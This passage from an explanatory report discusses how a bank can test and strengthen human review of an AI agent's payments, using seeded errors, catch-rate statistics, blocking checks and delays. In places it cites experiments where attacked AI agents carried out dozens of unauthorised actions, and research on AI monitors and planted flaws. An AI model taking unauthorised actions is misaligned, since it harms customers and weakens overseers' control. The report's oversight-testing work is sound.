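The cases show that three trained people can share a false belief and that a trader can confirm a total thousands of times too large. They don't show how often such failures happen, so Aldermoor needs its own records. It should log each wrong payment that a reviewer stops, with the reason, and each one that customers or reconciliation find later. The log will still omit errors that nobody discovers, unless the bank itself places some known errors in the queue.

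## How can a bank test a gate and make it catch more?

Aldermoor can measure its reviewers' catch rate by deliberately placing some wrong payments, called seeded errors, in the queue. Because the bank knows which payments it seeded, it can count the errors reviewers miss as well as the ones they catch.

Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Many X-ray machines project pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs onto pictures of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them feedback, and records how many they find.

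### Planting errors safely

A seeded payment must never be able to move money. Aldermoor could copy an old payment, change one detail and give the copy a hidden mark that makes the payment system refuse it, even after approval. The copy also has to stay out of the customer's balance and the cumulative totals. As a second safeguard, the receiving account can belong to the bank, so that if the block failed, the money would only go back to Aldermoor.

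Each seeded error needs an answer key. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test with 120 sets of synthetic audit documents, of which 100 contained exactly one error and 20 contained none. A file for each set recorded the type of error, the fields it affected and what a correct detection would look like. A bank should also define a correct detection, because a reviewer who refuses a seeded payment for an unrelated reason, or makes the wrong correction, such as changing £18,500 to £18,050, has not recognised the error.

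The planted errors should resemble real ones, so the best source is the bank's own log of wrong payments. Some should be omissions, such as a missing credit note. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, found that good test errors sometimes required deleting text.

The mix affects the result. Suppose Aldermoor plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 80.

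| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of the bank's expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 50 | 46 | 92% | 30% |
| Duplicate payment | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong account details | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The simple catch rate is 80 percent. If the bank weights each error type by its share of expected losses, the rate falls to about 69 percent, because reviewers are worst at catching the most expensive errors.

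To find out how often reviewers refuse correct payments, someone outside the team has to check the refusals of real payments against the invoices, because planted errors can't measure this. The bank should also record how long each case was open and what the reviewer changed.

### How many seeds are enough?

A catch rate from 100 seeds is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

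√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side, which gives 80 percent plus or minus 8 points. Quadrupling the number of seeds to 400 would halve the margin to 4 points. The result for wrong account details, based on only 20 seeds, is 50 percent plus or minus about 22 points.

If next month's rate is 88 percent, the improvement could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two such months is about 10 points. Comparisons between individual reviewers are even less reliable. With 20 seeds each, a reviewer who catches 16 and one who catches 13 may be equally good.

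Five seeds a day would give Aldermoor 100 in 20 working days. They would take 25 minutes of staff time a day and lengthen the mean wait from 7.6 to about 8.7 minutes at 54 real cases an hour.

### Reviewers behave differently when errors are common

Aldermoor's reviewers see about 430 real payments a day. If one in 500 is wrong, they receive just under one wrong payment a day, and five seeds would raise that to almost six. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the seeds will probably raise the catch rate they are supposed to measure.

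*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 practice trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any more false alarms. Later experiments in the series suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and was largely limited to targets resembling the practice ones.

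This is mostly good news for a bank, since seeding may improve the gate as well as test it. But a catch rate measured during a one-month trial won't hold after the seeds stop, so Aldermoor should keep planting them steadily. It should also vary the errors it plants, because a team that sees only decimal errors may get better at catching those without getting better at catching duplicates.

Staff should know the programme exists, but not which cases are seeds. When a reviewer approves a seed, the screen can show her the error straight away. Using the results mainly to punish people would encourage them to refuse anything doubtful. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that false alarms rise along with detections when targets are more common, so the bank has to monitor wrongful refusals whenever it changes the number of seeds.

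### Payments that never reach a reviewer

The catch rate covers only payments that stop at the gate. To find errors among the rest, the bank has to check a random sample of them against the invoices. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two errors, so a single month's sample can reveal a serious problem but can't measure the error rate precisely. Even if the sample contains no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent.

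*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of an American food-assistance programme, shows why the sample is useful even when the software that selects cases is good. It compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with a combined approach that added ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, which could find kinds of error the AI could not detect. When the AI found every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases and 27 reached it with the combined approach. At a lower detection rate, the numbers were 17 and 25.

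With estimates of both parts, Aldermoor can work out what the gate achieves overall. The formula from the £18,500 example applies again, now weighted by money:

share of expected loss prevented = share of value at risk that reaches reviewers × share of it they recognise × share of refusals that take effect

If 70 percent of the value at risk reaches reviewers, they recognise 60 percent of it, and 90 percent of refusals take effect, the gate prevents 37.8 percent of the expected loss (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). On an expected loss of £100,000 a year, it prevents £37,800 and lets £62,200 through.

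The formula also shows that improving recognition would help most. Perfect recognition would raise the total to 63 percent, sending everything to reviewers would raise it to 54 percent, and enforcing every refusal would raise it to only 42 percent. The 54 percent figure is optimistic, since reviewers with a much longer queue would probably recognise less.

The bank can test the whole chain by planting errors before the policy check instead of in the review queue, then counting how many would have ended in a payment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, in which a company plants flaws across its agents' activity and counts those that both the AI monitors and the people miss. The paper's figures show how little agent activity can reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week,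 and people read about 50 of them.

### Figures that mislead on their own

Banks already have figures on approvals, overrides and review times. As Anna, Ben and Carla showed, reviewers with the same approval rate can have very different catch rates. The override rate has the same weakness. It also counts harmless edits, so a reviewer who corrects the spelling of forty payment references looks more independent than one who stops a single £16,650 overpayment.

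Long reviews aren't necessarily careful. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the group that read a full log took longer but refused fewer unsafe requests than the group that saw the combined effect in one statement. A very short review time is more informative, because nobody can open and check an invoice in two seconds.

Asking reviewers how they feel about a gate can't replace testing it. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules felt as much in control as people who approved every action, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

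These figures can help explain changes in the seeded results. If the catch rate and review times both fall, the team may be rushing. If the catch rate falls but review times don't change, the agent may have started making a kind of error that the screen doesn't show.

### Approving a plan, or checking along the way

A bank can reduce the number of prompts by asking once about the agent's plan instead of at every step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency and repaying a credit card. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started, some could correct each step as it ran, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

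Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted any given flawed plan. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate overall. Their edits fixed a few bad plans but damaged some good ones. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Editing raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. In an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was right, editing lowered the share of correct results.

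The trip-planning task resembles the Westbrook Timber payment more closely. The assistant's plan was correct, but it often chose the wrong itinerary when it carried the plan out. Only 3 to 6 percent of results were right when nobody could intervene during the work, compared with 22 to 23 percent when people could correct each step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value at a lower level. For example, a person who approves the plan "Pay this week's invoices" cannot tell from it whether the assistant will pay £1,850 or £18,500 for the timber.

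*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for timing checks during a task. It weighs the time a person spends on each check against the time needed to trace an error and redo the work that followed it. Under the model, a person should check almost every step of a 16-step task if the agent gets 70 percent of steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99 percent right.

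They then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the points the model chose, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. The saving was about 29 percent when the error came early, but the checks slightly lengthened the task when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

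This is good evidence about saving time but weak evidence about catching errors. The model assumes that a person who checks the work sees whether it is right, and that the agent can redo whatever was wrong. Neither assumption is safe for a payment that has already left the bank. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checks that are compulsory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

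A bank can still apply the finding about early errors to large batches. If an agent has 3,000 invoices to process in a supplier's new layout, a reviewer could check its first ten results against the originals before it continues. She would have ten chances to notice a £40 overcharge that would otherwise repeat on all 3,000. She should still review large payments individually before they go out.

### Showing what the payment would do

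Hossain and colleagues tested a display that puts the user's original instruction at the top and describes the combined effect of the proposed action and the steps before it. The software builds this description from its own record of events and never uses the agent's account of its work. The description doesn't call the effect a violation, and the reviewer can open the recorded events it is based on.

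The earlier results leave it uncertain whether this arrangement works better than a full log. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong summary could create the automation bias it is meant to reduce. Aldermoor could test for this by including some wrong summaries among its seeded cases.

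The bank could show how a payment differs from its invoice, alongside the balance forecast suggested earlier. This takes little work, so the bank doesn't need to wait for stronger evidence before trying it.

### Having the reviewer look up the facts

A reviewer who reads "£18,500, matches invoice" before opening the invoice already has an answer in mind. Aldermoor could extend the typed-amount check from blocked payments to ordinary reviews and hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has entered her own.

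The case for having reviewers type the total from the invoice is indirect. The Revlon payment went out because three people started from the same belief, and in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, only about half the attempts produced any evidence that could have exposed the hidden defect. Typing the total forces the reviewer to produce evidence that could expose an error. The reviewer can still misread the invoice, and a forged invoice will match a payment to the forger.

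Typing the figure also takes time. In the queueing example, an extra half-minute per case made waits very long for five reviewers at 54 cases an hour. A sixth reviewer would cut the mean wait to three minutes. If Aldermoor can't pay for one, it could ask for the typed figure only on first payments to new payees and on very large amounts.

### Software that blocks, and software that only warns

Automated checks that can stop an action have stronger experimental support than any change to the screen. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents in simulated office tasks, with 120 attacks on each. The agents carried out 52 and 58 unauthorised actions without a blocking check, and six and seven with one. Each agent completed more than 100 legitimate tasks without the check and four fewer with it. When the check had incomplete records and blocked every case it could not assess,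 the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77 percent. Sending those cases to a person instead would avoid much of that loss.

People may approve bad actions even when software flags all of them for review. In one group of Yan's experiment, an AI model sorted the 18 actions in advance, let eight run and sent ten to the 44 participants. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved the seven 46 percent of the time. By contrast, when people in the rule-setting group had chosen "never" for a kind of action, the software blocked all 31 unrequested actions that the rule covered.

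A bank should therefore let software refuse a payment outright when the facts are clear, for example when the same invoice has already been paid in full. When two readings of a scanned invoice differ, the facts are less clear, so a person should decide. Anthropic's comparison also favoured software over people for obviously dangerous commands, though in a different field.

If a program that compares every payment with its invoice stops half of the expected loss, and the gate prevents 37.8 percent of the rest, together they prevent about 69 percent. The reviewers' catch rate will probably fall after the program arrives, because the program removes the easy errors before reviewers see them, so a manager shouldn't read the fall as carelessness.

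Hard limits work best on exact values, such as an amount or an account number. Yan also built a system that used a language model to decide which tools a "never" rule should cover. It would have failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the forbidden categories. A limit of £1 million per payment needs no such judgement, but it will stop only very large errors, as the Citigroup cases showed.

### Time to undo a mistake

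A delay gives the customer, the reconciliation team or another program a chance to find an error before the money leaves the bank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving users a short window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel a medium-risk action. This design proposal is untested, and 30 seconds is too short for a business owner who is driving.

The Westbrook Timber invoice isn't due until Thursday. If the agreement with the customer allows it, Aldermoor could schedule Monday's payment for Wednesday afternoon and send the furniture maker a message with the payee and amount. The delay costs nothing unless the merchant offers a discount for early payment.

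Recovering more money after a mistake also helps with payments that no reviewer sees. If delays and recall arrangements cut the unrecoverable share from 60 to 30 percent, they halve the expected loss on every payment they cover, which is more than the gate in the example achieves. However, a delay only helps if it is long enough for someone to check the payment and someone actually does.

### The £18,500 payment again

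Aldermoor can combine these remedies without making the reviewer's job much longer. When the agent asks to pay £18,500, a separate program reads the original invoice and finds £1,850. It must not use the figure that the agent extracted, or it would repeat the agent's mistake. Because the two amounts differ, the program blocks approval and sends the case to a reviewer. Her first screen doesn't show either figure:

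```
Westbrook Timber: first payment to this supplier
Customer's instruction: pay every invoice due this week

[The supplier's original invoice, shown in full]

Type the total from the invoice:           £ [            ]
Type the account number from the invoice:    [            ]

[Continue]
```

She types 1850.00 and the account number. The second screen reads:

```
You entered £1,850.00.
The agent has asked to pay £18,500.00.

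If this payment goes out:
- the customer's balance will fall from £30,000 to £11,500
- the supplier will receive £16,650 more than the invoice total

[Refuse]   [Correct to £1,850.00]   [Ask the customer]
```

This screen has no "approve" button, because approval would contradict what she has just typed. A link at the bottom opens the agent's explanation. If she corrects the amount, the harness creates a new request for £1,850, and her approval covers only that amount and account. The bank also saves her refusal under the invoice number, so a later attempt to pay £18,500 comes back to her.

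Since Westbrook Timber is new, she still has to check that the supplier is genuine, perhaps by asking the furniture maker whether it ordered the timber. The corrected payment then waits until Wednesday.

Aldermoor should test the new screen before relying on it. It could randomly assign seeded errors to the old and new screens and compare the catch rates. It would need about 150 seeded errors per screen to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent. At five a day across both screens, that would take about three months.

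### Is a weak gate worth keeping?

Even if the redesign fails and reviewers still catch only 13.6 percent of wrong payments, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the gate could save more than it costs on very large payments. At the error and recovery rates used earlier, reviewing a £500,000 payment would cost £6 and save about £82 on average.

A bank also has reasons to keep the gate that don't depend on its catch rate. A named reviewer gives the customer and the regulator someone who can explain a decision. People who might misuse an agent may hold back if they know that a colleague could look at the payment. Ms Hale, whose loan the agent is set to refuse, may know something that isn't in any database, and she needs someone with the authority to take it into account. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so tests before launch will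 miss some failures, which a reviewer may notice.

These are good reasons to involve a person, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" every few seconds does little for any of them. She can't explain a payment she didn't examine. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had the evidence, time and authority to refuse. Deterrence lasts only while people believe someone is looking. An officer who phones Ms Hale would serve her better than one who confirms her refusal in eight seconds.

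The greater danger is that the gate leads managers to take more risk. Suppose a gate prevents 37.8 percent of losses. If managers then let the agent handle twice as much money because "a person approves everything", the bank loses about 24 percent more than it would have lost at the original volume with no gate. The gate's benefit disappears once the money at risk grows by about 61 percent.

A gate that prevents few losses is therefore still worth keeping if the bank doesn't rely on it to prevent more. Aldermoor's risk committee should see the measured share of losses the gate prevents, with its margin of error, whenever someone proposes a higher limit for the agent. If the gate exists mainly so that customers can be heard, the bank should staff it for phone calls and leave it out of any estimate of how many wrong payments the bank stops.
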